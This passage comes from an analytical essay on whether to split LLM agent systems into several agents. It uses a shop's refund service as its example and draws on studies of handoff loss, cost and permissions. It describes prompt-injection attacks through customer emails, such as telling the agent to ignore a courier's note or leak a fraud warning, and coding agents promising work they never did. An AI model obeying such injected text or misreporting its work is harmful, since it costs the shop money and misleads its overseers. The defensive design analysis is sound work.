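Voting also couldn't have made up for information lost in the handoffs. Anchan and Sen point out that the success rate over L steps can't exceed exp(−(L − 1)h), where h is the loss per handoff, however good the voting is. Even a loss of one in a million per handoff would limit MAKER's success rate to about 35%. MAKER avoids this by passing on the position of every disk, which is all the next agent needs to know. A refund ticket can't be as complete, because nobody can list in advance everything in a customer's email that might matter.

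Meyerson and colleagues say a single-agent system could not achieve this result. That is true of a model that has to write out a million moves in one growing context. But they acknowledge that a program can solve the puzzle, and a single agent that can run code could write such a program. They also gave MAKER the steps in advance, and working out the steps is often the hard part of a real job.

The theorem and the experiments conflict much less once their assumptions are side by side.

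| | Tran and Kiela | Anchan and Sen | Meyerson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a long context reduce accuracy? | No in the theorem; yes in the tests with damaged text | Yes, steeply | Yes |
| What does the next agent receive? | Messages about earlier steps | A short note | The complete state |
| Who gets more computation? | Nobody; same limit on reasoning tokens | Same limit per step, plus tokens for notes | MAKER, for repeated votes |
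| Which design wins? | Usually one agent | The split system, from 20 transactions | The split system |

Most business tasks fall somewhere between these cases, so a builder has to find out how quickly accuracy falls as the context grows and how much each handoff loses. Anchan and Sen measured the handoff loss with paired runs, which are fairly easy to copy. The shop could run its refund decision on 300 old cases, first with the original email in the context and then with only the ticket, and compare the mistakes.

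### The bill in tokens

Splitting a system can also take more tokens and time, even when no information is lost. Anthropic finds that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks, because each agent needs its own copy of the background and the agents send one another messages and summaries to coordinate. A multi-agent system often takes longer even when its agents work in parallel, because it does much more computation. According to Anthropic, the main benefit of parallel agents is that they search more thoroughly.

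Suppose Design A costs 1 cent per email and a split system costs 3 to 10 cents. At 500 emails a day, the shop would pay an extra 10 to 45 euros a day for the split system. If each wrong ticket costs 40 euros, the split would have to prevent one mistake in every 2,000 emails to cover the extra 10 euros, or one in about every 440 to cover the extra 45.

But the overhead varies a lot. On ledgers of 100 transactions, the split system that Anchan and Sen tested generated about as many tokens as the single agent, roughly 10,000 per ledger. It read only a tenth as many tokens as the single agent did, because the single agent reread its whole history at every step. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, and most of the extra tokens went into notes. A refund is a short task, so it is more like the second case. Design B also saves tokens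 by using ordinary code, rather than a model, to pass the ticket along.

### Divide by what each part needs to know

Developers often divide an agent by job role, with a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer. Anthropic tried these roles in one experiment, and the subagents used more tokens on coordinating than on the work.

Anthropic advises dividing work where the parts need different information. One agent can research the Asian market while another researches the European one, since neither needs the other's notes. One agent can build the visible part of a website and another the server behind it if a precise interface connects the two parts. But a single agent should plan, write and test a feature, because handoffs between those stages lose context. A separate context is most useful for a lookup that produces more than about 1,000 tokens, of which the main task needs only a few.

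An audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen summarise, shows how much the choice of boundary can matter. The task was to work through investors' transactions using long tables of prices. An expert gave each investor's data to separate agents and had ordinary code coordinate them. With GPT-5, this design scored 96.5, compared with 57.0 for asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, and cost about 16% more. Software that designed the split automatically gained at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost. The expert's design barely changed the older GPT-4o's score, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, because a fresh context can't help a model that already fails when the context is short.

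### One agent does the writing

Agents that act at the same time can also produce work that doesn't fit together. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, gives the example of an orchestrator that has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird and asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. Even if both understand the task, they may choose different visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan's principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, which will conflict when agents act separately.

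His remedy in 2025 was to share the full trace with every agent, or preferably to use only one agent. One of his examples comes from 2024, when large models were bad at producing correctly formatted code edits. Builders commonly had them describe each change in words and let a small model rewrite the file. The small model sometimes misread a slightly ambiguous description and made the wrong edit. Once large models could edit reliably, builders mostly removed this handoff and let one model decide on the change and make it.

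By April 2026, Cognition had softened its position. Yan reported that multi-agent systems work in practice if "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes all the changes and the others contribute information or criticism. The company's clean-context reviewer fits this rule. Cognition had also begun to let one Devin manage others on larger projects, but this took more work than expected. The managing agents gave overly detailed instructions without enough context on the code, and acted as if the other agents had access to the same information. Agents also didn't pass important discoveries to one another unless Cognition had built that in.

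*CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, gives two coding agents one feature each to add to the same program at the same time. The features are compatible, but both require changes to the same or closely connected code. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the success rate of one agent that built both features.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that letting the agents message each other throughout had almost no effect on the results. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that adding a certain section to its own copy of the code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part, and did so. Other agents left direct questions unanswered or promised work they never did.

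The researchers chose more than 650 tasks for their potential to cause conflict, so the result is weak evidence about features that don't overlap. It also comes from models released in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the researchers expect training for cooperation to help, and that better prompts alone won't be enough. Until such training works, a builder with two overlapping features should give both to the same agent. Bad divisions can cause even larger losses. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment in which extra agents cut performance on sequential planning by up to 70%.

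### A tax calculation divided five ways

Most comparisons change the tools, instructions and number of agents at once. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tried to change only how much of the job each agent does. The task, working out the value-added tax on a sale between two countries, has five parts: classify the goods, decide which country's rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the business customer has to pay the tax to the authorities.

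Santos compared an ordinary single agent with four systems whose orchestrator was ordinary code. These systems divided the five parts among one, two, three or five workers. Each design handled 40 invented cases five times.

| Design | Correct (%) | Tokens per case | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no orchestrator | 75.5 | 11,899 | 11.8 |
| One worker | 72.0 | 11,317 | 12.1 |
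| Two workers | 83.0 | 14,590 | 15.8 |
| Three workers | 83.0 | 13,591 | 16.7 |
| Five workers | 77.0 | 15,845 | 18.4 |

Systems with two or three workers did best, and the point where failed runs first went wrong suggests why. The single agent's first mistake was in choosing the country in 30 of its 49 failed runs. The two-worker system never went wrong first at that step, because one worker handled only the classification and the country. Dividing the work among five workers moved most of the first mistakes to the final handoff, where one worker had to combine records that four others had written. Of that system's 46 failures, 39 began there.

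The systems with several workers also used more tokens, so Santos gave the single agent longer instructions, worked examples and room for notes until it used roughly as many as the two-worker system. Its accuracy rose only to 76.5%, which is 6.5 points below the two-worker system, with a 95% interval from 16.5 points below to 2.5 points above. Under a rule Santos set in advance, this result means the advantage may come from the extra tokens. The results favour the split, but 40 cases are too few to be conclusive, and Santos estimates that a proper test would need about 90.

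In another test, the system made a worker restart partway through the job. This made little difference to most designs, but the single-worker design reached 88%, the best result in the study, using about 2.9 times its usual number of tokens. Santos suspects that redoing the whole calculation and keeping a version that passed the automatic checks worked as a filter. A team that can use more tokens might gain more accuracy by having one agent redo the work than by adding another agent.

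The boundaries did the most harm when a record was wrong but well formed. Santos replaced one worker's output with a false record that passed every format check. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker, and by 46 to 48.5 points with two, three or five. Workers treated the records they received as settled facts, just as the refund component did with the lamp ticket. The single agent lost only 19.5 points, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Santos inserted the false record after the agent had already filled in the other parts.

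A mistake in the experiment shows how easily a handoff can go wrong. The first specification left the invoice amounts out of what the last worker received. Some designs still worked because an earlier worker happened to repeat the amounts in its output, but the two-worker system failed every case that needed them. Santos corrected the specification and reran the main comparison.

### When permissions and context call for different boundaries

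The system with five workers had the narrowest permissions in the tax study. Each worker had only the tools and data for its own part, as least privilege recommends. The system scored six points below those with two and three workers, though the gap could be chance. The narrow permissions also added little security here, since the tools could only look things up. But the same conflict between security and performance can arise where permissions matter, because the boundary that best limits damage may separate a component from information it needs.

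Letting one agent make all the changes while the others only read serves both aims, because only that agent needs write permission. But the aims conflict over what that agent should see. Yan's 2025 advice to share full traces would show the customer's email to the component that can pay refunds, and Design B is meant to prevent that.

The shop can estimate what this boundary costs. If the ticket has a handoff loss of 0.02, like the summaries in the ledger example, about ten of the 500 daily refunds will go wrong because the ticket left something out. At 40 euros each, that comes to 400 euros a day, far more than the 10 to 45 euros for extra tokens. On these assumed figures, the shop should probably improve the ticket before it tries to reduce spending on model calls.

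A better ticket can reduce the handoff loss without weakening the boundary. Adding a field for the number of affected items fixed the lamp problem, and the field can't carry an instruction because it accepts only a number. If more such fields reduced the loss to 0.002, the shop would have about one such mistake a day instead of ten. Fixed fields only cover problems that somebody foresaw, so the ticket also needs a "something else" reason code that sends the email to a member of staff.

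The shop could also move the boundary so that one component reads both the email and the order and proposes a refund, while ordinary code holds the payment credential. The proposal would contain an order number, a reason code and an amount, all of which a hostile email can already influence in Design B. The code would make the same checks as before, so an attacker would gain little power over payments. The component proposing the refund would also have the information that only one lamp was broken. That component would now read order records as well as strangers' text, so the shop would have to restrict it to the confirmed sender's own orders.

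This arrangement keeps the limit on payments but makes errors harder for the engineer and the auditor to trace. If the component proposes 80 euros for one broken lamp, nobody can tell from the proposal alone whether it misread the email or misapplied the refund rules. The shop could require the component to fill in the old ticket before it decides, but the ticket would then contain only what the component reported reading, and the decision could still depend on anything else in the email.

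## What happens to the case as base models improve

Moving the boundary would make the shop's service more accurate but its records less informative. A better base model makes it tempting to remove the boundary altogether. If one model could read the email, apply the return rules to the order and write the reply without mistakes, passing the request through a ticket could only lose information.

Critics of divided systems expect the case for division to weaken almost everywhere as models improve. They argue that builders divide the work because a model loses track of long contexts, plans badly or misses its own mistakes. Training gradually removes these weaknesses, but every handoff still uses tokens and loses details. A division that helped last year's model can therefore hold back this year's. The builder may not notice, because the system still works as well as it did before.

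### Parts that newer models outgrew

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made context resets unnecessary. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes two other changes that weaken the case for separate contexts.

The first concerns lookups, as in the customer support example, where a subagent reads a long order history and returns the few tokens that matter. A model that is good at programming can do this without a subagent. It calls the order tool from a short program that passes only the fields it needs into its context. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 filter its own tool results this way, its accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

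When an agent's context fills up during a long task, the agent can summarise its history and continue from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. On BrowseComp, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. A builder who split a long search among several Sonnet agents to keep their contexts short would have much less reason to do so with Opus 4.6.

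These are a vendor's figures, and the newer models are probably better at searching as well as summarising. But compaction is also a kind of handoff, in which a model summarises its work for its own later use. If newer models write better summaries for themselves, they can probably write better ones for other agents too. Smaller handoff losses favour the divided system in Anchan and Sen's crossover calculation, so better summaries help both divided and undivided systems.

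### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether stronger models gain less from working in teams. They compared a single agent with four team designs, using the same prompts and tools and a matched budget of reasoning tokens:

- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and software joins their answers without comparing them.
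- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three subagents and checks their work.
- **Peer:** three agents debate as equals.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also message one another.

The study tested all five designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight models on two more. That makes 260 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst teams. For example, the 80.8% gain in the first row is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

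| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | Peer, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | Peer, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
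| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The financial questions divide naturally because one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations. But PlanCraft requires actions in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the materials and crafted it. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

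Across all the benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. Kim and colleagues found, as the critics would predict, that teams helped less when the single agent was already good at the task, and put the turning point at a success rate of about 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano went from 5% alone to 35% in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 75% to 70%. By this rule, adding agents to a refund service whose single agent gets nine cases in ten right should not improve its accuracy.

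Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams but only 4.4 in centralised ones, where the orchestrator checks the work. These figures estimate, from the text of the runs, how much extra work failed coordination caused. The number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and it could not have risen 17-fold because the single agent already failed 53% of tasks. The comparison still supports having something check the agents' outputs before combining them, but it is little help in estimating how much money a bad refund would cost.

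### How firm the threshold is

The 45% threshold comes from a formula fitted to the 260 results. Leaving out its other terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression is zero when P is 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. But the first number is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. This uncertainty alone could put the turning point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

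The second number, which implies that teams become less useful as single agents improve, is also uncertain. It is statistically significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for the similarity of results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding. However, the single agent's success rate by itself is the term that clearly remains significant after the correction, and it mainly shows that teams also do well on tasks that one agent does well. A related term also remains significant, and it suggests that designs which amplify errors lose more when the single agent is already good.

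In a further check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases. The published scores give this result (15 of 16 cases) if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. But each score comes from only 20 tasks and could easily be off by 20 percentage points, so the best of four will often beat the single agent's by luck. Luck can also make the rule look better, because a single agent that has a bad run may score below 45%, and then almost any team will seem to help.

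The averages support the rule less well. Single agents succeeded on 34.4% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, well below the threshold, but three of the four team designs did worse. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well, after an audit found faulty tests and evidence that models had seen some of the problems in training, which could let a single agent recall a fix without help from other agents.

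The complete formula explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. A simpler formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little. The complete formula did correctly predict the best design for 87% of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for each model, and another design did better each time.

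It is also unclear how closely the budgets matched. The centralised teams and the single agents had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps because the matched budget covered reasoning but not messages. This would make the teams' losses count more heavily against dividing the work, and it would mean that their gains took more tokens.

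The three newer models still did better in teams. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, Gemini 3 Pro 36% and 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash 34% and 48%. These results also use the best of four teams, though each score comes from a larger set of tasks. They show that a new model isn't automatically above the threshold. People also tend to give better models harder work, so a single agent that excels at last year's tasks may fail most of the new ones.

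*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the later version of the paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The rule is a reason to test a single agent before testing a team, but it doesn't justify skipping the team test.

### The same teams with a newer model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of better models more directly in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*. They took three multi-agent systems whose developers had reported large gains with OpenAI's ChatGPT and reran them with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each test. The first two tests are short programming problems, and the third is school mathematics.

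| Test | ChatGPT, one agent | ChatGPT, team | Gemini, one agent | Gemini, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0 | 87.7 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| MBPP | 52.2 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| GSM8K | 77 | 85 | 93.8 | 94.6 |

Some narrowing was inevitable, since an agent that already gets 94% right has little room to improve. The share of the single agent's mistakes that the team removed is a fairer measure, but it also fell, from 63% to 31% on HumanEval, from 33% to 6% on MBPP and from 35% to 13% on GSM8K. The older figures come from the developers of the multi-agent systems, who may have presented them favourably, so the real decline could be smaller.

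The team still did consistently better on AIME, a set of competition problems that was the hardest mathematics test in the study. But it read about 220 times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote 11 times as many.

Gao and colleagues also compared results from Gemini 1.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash question by question. Both designs solved more questions with the newer model, but the number that only the team solved stayed about the same, as did the number that only the single agent solved. So the team's advantage doesn't always shrink as models improve. Gao and colleagues suggest that the hardest part of a task limits both designs, and that a better model helps both designs with that part.

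### Divisions that only strong models can use

Teams of agents may perform poorly because the work is badly divided. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared teams designed automatically by six frameworks with a simpler method, which asks one model the same question five times and takes the most common answer. The simpler method usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many of the automatic designs gave agents different titles but the same work, so in effect they also asked one question repeatedly.

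Improving the model also helped more than adding agents. GPT-5 with the simple method reliably beat the most elaborate teams built on GPT-4o and used less than half as many tokens.

The task with investors and share prices, on which an expert's division of the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, gave a different result. Each of its 588 test problems contains 30 days of prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The question is which investor could have reached a given profit or loss first, or last. In the expert's design, a model first turns the question into a structured description. For each investor, one agent then finds the relevant prices and another does the calculations.

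The improvement was larger for stronger models, which is the opposite of what the critics expect. The expert's design barely helped GPT-4o, but it added 10 points to GPT-OSS-120B's score and 39.5 points to GPT-5's. GPT-5 also scored above 45% before the division, so the division went against Kim's rule.

Jwalapuram and colleagues designed the task to suit several agents, and the expert knew the task's structure in advance. The main comparison was with a model that reasoned in text and voted, so we don't know how well a single agent that could write and run code would have done. But the result shows that a better model can make a good division of work more valuable.

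In the WybeCoder experiment, dividing the proof helped only Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that the benefit of division depends on more than a model's general strength, so a builder can't predict it from the model's overall ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score working alone and lost 7.4 percentage points when the proof was divided, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 11.4. If stronger models simply needed less help, Opus should have lost the most. Gloeckle and colleagues also found anecdotal signs that the divided system coped well with long jobs, where it kept improving proofs about sorting programs over hundreds of model calls.

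### Why Cognition changed its mind

Better models can also be better at delegating. Cognition advised against multi-agent systems in June 2025, but in April 2026 it advised using a few kinds of them. Yan attributes the change partly to the models, which he says now understand the limits of their own context and know how to summarise it for a collaborator, whether human or AI.

Use of Devin among Cognition's largest customers also grew about eightfold in six months. Once people run that many agents, planning and reviewing take up more of their time, so they start assigning those tasks to agents too. The best models had also become expensive, which gave builders a reason to use them for only part of a job.

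Before this, most multi-agent products gave their subagents read-only jobs such as searching the web or code. Yan says these subagents resembled tool calls more than collaborators. Reviewer and manager agents have since become practical, but he reports that groups of agents writing in parallel still see little real use. He calls loosely organised swarms "mostly a distraction". The best-known swarm demonstrations, including a web browser and a compiler, had a simple test of success that most software projects lack.

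Yan expects new models to fix some of the remaining communication problems, such as agents not passing on discoveries, because developers have not yet trained models in settings that require it. This is a company's forecast about products it sells, but it identifies a specific skill that training could improve. If the forecast is right, some of the losses in today's comparisons come from models having had little training in working together.

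### Roles chosen by the model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, made a similar forecast in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025). It expected multi-agent systems to become more common but fixed roles to disappear. At the time, the instructions for Anthropic's research system specified a search subagent, a citations subagent and how many agents to start. Epoch AI compared such instructions to telling a model to think step by step, which training later made unnecessary. It expected developers to train models to decide for themselves when to start other agents and how to divide the work.

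Epoch AI bases its case for using several agents on speed and scale. Anthropic's research system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, and parallel tool calls cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. The system also used 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent. Epoch AI acknowledges that many such gains come from the extra tokens, but argues that one agent may not be able to use that many tokens well in a single context. It also believes that most economically valuable tasks can be divided, but calls the actual share an open question.

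The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude is getting better at judging when a job needs a fresh context, and that letting Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. This is much smaller than the earlier 90.2% gain, although the tests and baselines differ. Cognition was still fixing its managing agents' behaviour by hand in April 2026.

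If the forecast is right, better models will lead to more components, but people will design fewer boundaries between them. This could improve accuracy but make the system harder to govern. The engineer could replay the mail reader on saved emails because the same component had handled all of them. If the model divides each case differently, a component that fails may not exist the next day. An auditor would find roles that nobody had approved, and the shop would have to set permissions for each task instead of writing them in advance for each component.

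The shop could let a model choose how many agents read a long complaint, while the shop's own configuration determines which credentials exist and which of them can be used to make payments. The model could then divide the reading differently whenever that helped, but could not create an agent with more authority than the configuration allowed.

### Drexler's services and Gwern's agents

Writers disagreed about specialised and general AI systems well before language models could do such work. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen responded to people who hoped to keep AI safe by building tools that only give advice. He argued that such tools would lose out to agents that act. Having a person approve every step slows the system down, so companies have an incentive to remove that person. Agents can also decide which data to collect, which experiments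 to run and how to use their computing time, so they should learn more from the same resources than a tool that waits for questions.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described another route, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. He expected advanced AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task. Some services would create new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything. This model can include agents, but it doesn't need one agent that has every ability and pursues broad goals of its own. Drexler thought this would make AI easier to control, because people could inspect the separate services and have some check others.

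The success of coding agents supports Gwern's economic argument. Companies now let models act because checking every suggestion takes too long. The refund service faces the same pressure, since a competitor that drops staff approval for large refunds will answer its customers sooner. Gwern's argument explains why a business may remove a boundary that protects it if the boundary's only visible effect is delay, but it doesn't establish that removing it is wise.

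Drexler was right that people would divide AI systems into services, but many of these services now share one general model. The mail reader and the reply writer in Design B could be the same model with different instructions. This weakens the case for safety through specialisation. A narrow translation program isn't capable of issuing a refund, but the mail reader probably is, and only its missing credential stops it. As general models improve, safety therefore has to depend more on limited permissions, where Drexler's picture relied on limited ability.

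### What a better model leaves undone

The experiments comparing teams with single agents measure accuracy, and many also measure cost, but they do not measure repair time, audit quality or the damage a manipulated agent can do. A team that scores no better than a single agent could still be easier to govern, or it could be both less accurate and harder to govern.

Better models reduce the value of faster debugging because there is less to debug. If the refund service improves from 97% to 99.7% correct, its 500 daily refunds will include 1.5 mistakes instead of 15. Each mistake may be as hard to trace as before, and testing will take more effort, because 300 saved emails would reveal only about one error. But with fewer mistakes to trace, the shop has less reason to add extra boundaries that make tracing easier.

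This reasoning doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. Suppose a new model refuses 99.9% of malicious emails instead of 99%. An attacker who had a 63% chance of at least one success with 100 emails now needs 1,000 emails for the same chance, and emails cost almost nothing. The shop may also trust the better model with a higher refund limit. If the limit rises from 100 to 1,000 euros, the expected loss per malicious email goes back to one euro, and each successful attack costs ten times as much.

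Stronger models may also get past boundaries that held weaker ones, which Anthropic worried would happen with narrowly scoped tokens. An attacker who obtained an agent's tokens could use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and assign work to them. Better models also gave Anthropic a reason to separate more of its infrastructure, because a single container became a bottleneck once models could work in several environments at the same time.

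The effect on audits is harder to predict. A better model may describe its decisions more clearly. But it will also find more tasks easy, and in the DeepMind study of written reasoning, models had the most trouble hiding what they were doing when the tasks were hard. Auditors may therefore depend more on records of what each component received and did.

Faster progress also makes replaceable parts more useful, because somebody has to test each better model as an upgrade, and older models can become unavailable. Kim and colleagues had to leave Claude Sonnet 3.7 out of their last two benchmarks because Anthropic had withdrawn it. Xu and Wu found with OpenAI's models that an upgrade can raise the average score and still break cases that used to work.

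When the shop tests a new model, it should therefore also retest the divisions by comparing refund decisions made from the email with those made from the ticket. If the model makes fewer mistakes with the email, the shop can merge the contexts and leave the payment credential with ordinary code, since the accuracy test gives no reason to move it.

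## Getting the same properties from a single agent

If ordinary code can hold the payment credential, the shop may not need several agents. Much of the shop's protection in Design B already comes from ordinary code, which enforces the refund limit, checks that the order belongs to the sender, and keeps the running total and the log. A builder could put the same code around one agent.

### Design C: one agent with changing permissions

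In Design C, one agent handles each refund from start to finish in a single context. The harness takes the agent through four stages and gives it different tools at each. Every tool call passes through a gate, which is ordinary code that either carries out the call or blocks it and records why.

| Stage | What the agent can do | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open one email and file a ticket | Every field holds a permitted value |
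| Look up | Read the order named on the ticket | The order belongs to the confirmed sender |
| Refund | Request one refund, or pass the case to staff | The cap, the price less earlier refunds, and the customer's running total |
| Reply | Send one message | The recipient is the confirmed sender |

As with the mail reader in Design B, the harness starts a new agent for each email.

In Anthropic's Managed Agents, the agent never holds a credential. When it needs an outside service, it calls a proxy, which receives a token linked to the session. The proxy fetches the real credential from a vault, calls the service and returns the result. For Git, a tool for storing versions of code, Managed Agents uses the access token to set up the connection before the agent starts, so the agent can upload changes without handling the token.

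Anthropic built this after keeping credentials in the same container as the code the model wrote, where a prompt injection could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic distrusts narrower tokens, which would have been an easier fix, because they rest on "an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". For example, an agent with a token that can only read orders could still copy every customer's address, one order at a time.

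The vault stops an agent from leaking its credential, but not from misusing it through the proxy. If a hostile email takes over the agent in Design C, the agent can still request any refund the gate allows. The gate's limits, like a narrow token's, depend on the assumption that somebody has foreseen what an agent could do with permitted calls, such as splitting a 270-euro refund into three. The warning therefore justifies using a vault, but is a poor reason to give up narrow scopes.

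### How Design C compares with Design B

In Design C, as in Design B, the engineer investigating the lamp refund would find 80 euros on the ticket and could replay the reading stage alone on the saved email. She would know less about the later stages, because the agent still has the email when it decides on the refund. It could file a ticket for 80 euros, then notice that only one lamp broke and refund 40. That would be good for the shop, but the engineer could no longer explain the refund from the ticket.

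The auditor would similarly lose the ability to rule out any sentence in the email as an influence on the coat refund, as in Design A. The payment log would still show which stage made the payment and under which standing instruction, because the gate can use a different credential at each stage.

Replacing the model is easier than in Design A, because the harness can call a different one at each stage. But the shop would have to test a new model for the refund stage on everything the earlier stages leave in the context, including the previous model's notes. In Design B, the shop can test the refund component on tickets and orders.

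Both designs have the same payment limits because the same code enforces them. Their exposure differs in the decisions the code leaves to the model.

### Text that outlasts the permission to read it

By the refund stage, the agent can no longer open emails, but the one it opened is still in its context. Suppose the order record includes a courier's note that the parcel arrived intact, and the agent's instructions are to send such cases to staff. A fraudulent email claims that a lamp arrived broken and that the courier's notes should be ignored because its system has a known fault. In Design B, the refund component receives the reason code "damaged" and the courier's note, and nothing in its input casts doubt on the note. In Design C, the agent reads the note with the false explanation already in its context. If it accepts the explanation and requests the refund, the gate will allow it because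 the order, the amount and the customer all pass.

The shop could put this rule in the gate as well, so that code blocks automatic refunds when the courier reports an intact parcel. Each rule moved into the gate makes the two designs more alike. But code can't make some judgments, such as whether a photograph shows a broken lamp, and the single agent remains more exposed on those.

The reply stage has the same weakness. The gate makes sure the message goes to the confirmed sender, but the context now contains the order record as well as the attacker's instructions. If the record includes an internal fraud warning, the attacker can use the email to ask the agent to repeat it. The reply writer in Design B never receives the order record.

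The harness could fix this by erasing everything except the ticket before the look-up stage. The log would still hold the email for the engineer and the auditor. But the agent would then decide on the refund in a fresh context, with its own permissions and no customer text beyond the checked ticket. This is the boundary from Design B, even if the shop still calls the system one agent. It also brings back the handoff loss, because the agent can't reread the email before refunding 80 euros. CaMeL and the two-model pattern rely on a similar separation.

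### Permissions that follow the task

Fixed stages work for refunds, but not for a general office assistant, which needs different permissions for each request. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, advises developers to scope permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity. An assistant given access to a database for one task would lose it when the task ended, and any further access would need explicit authorisation.

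Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small language model can work out which permissions each task needs. The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task's label listed which of 15 permissions it required, such as reading a database or sending external email.

Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the tasks. Given a task description, the model estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. The system grants a permission only if the estimate passes a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions, and the permission is on a fixed list for the department. A few rules also forbid dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests.

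The table shows the results on the other 100 tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 for comparison. Haiku received six examples and no special training.

| Outcome | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks refused at least one permission they needed | 21% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should wrongly refuse permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks. It should also have an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning about 90% of the permissions it grants are needed. No threshold setting met both conditions. At a refusal rate of 21%, about one task in five would stop or wait for a person.

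The security results look better. Noyan compared the system with an agent that always holds all 15 permissions, and weighted the permissions by risk. The department lists alone removed 27.9% of this weighted access. Adding the trained model, with stricter thresholds, raised the figure to 84.4%. But the score also rises when the system removes permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The department lists are also broad, and Engineering's covers 26 of the 31 possible risk points. The result is a good argument for setting permissions by task rather than by department, but the comparison doesn't include narrow components like the mail reader.

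The rules against dangerous pairs removed nothing further while the trained model was working. Without the model, they reduced three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6% but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

All 600 tasks were harmless, so the test did not measure resistance to attack. Noyan warns that the model will grant too many permissions if an attacker can influence the task description. If the shop used such a model, it would have to base permissions on the shop's own standing instructions and never on a customer's email.

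### Elastic least privilege

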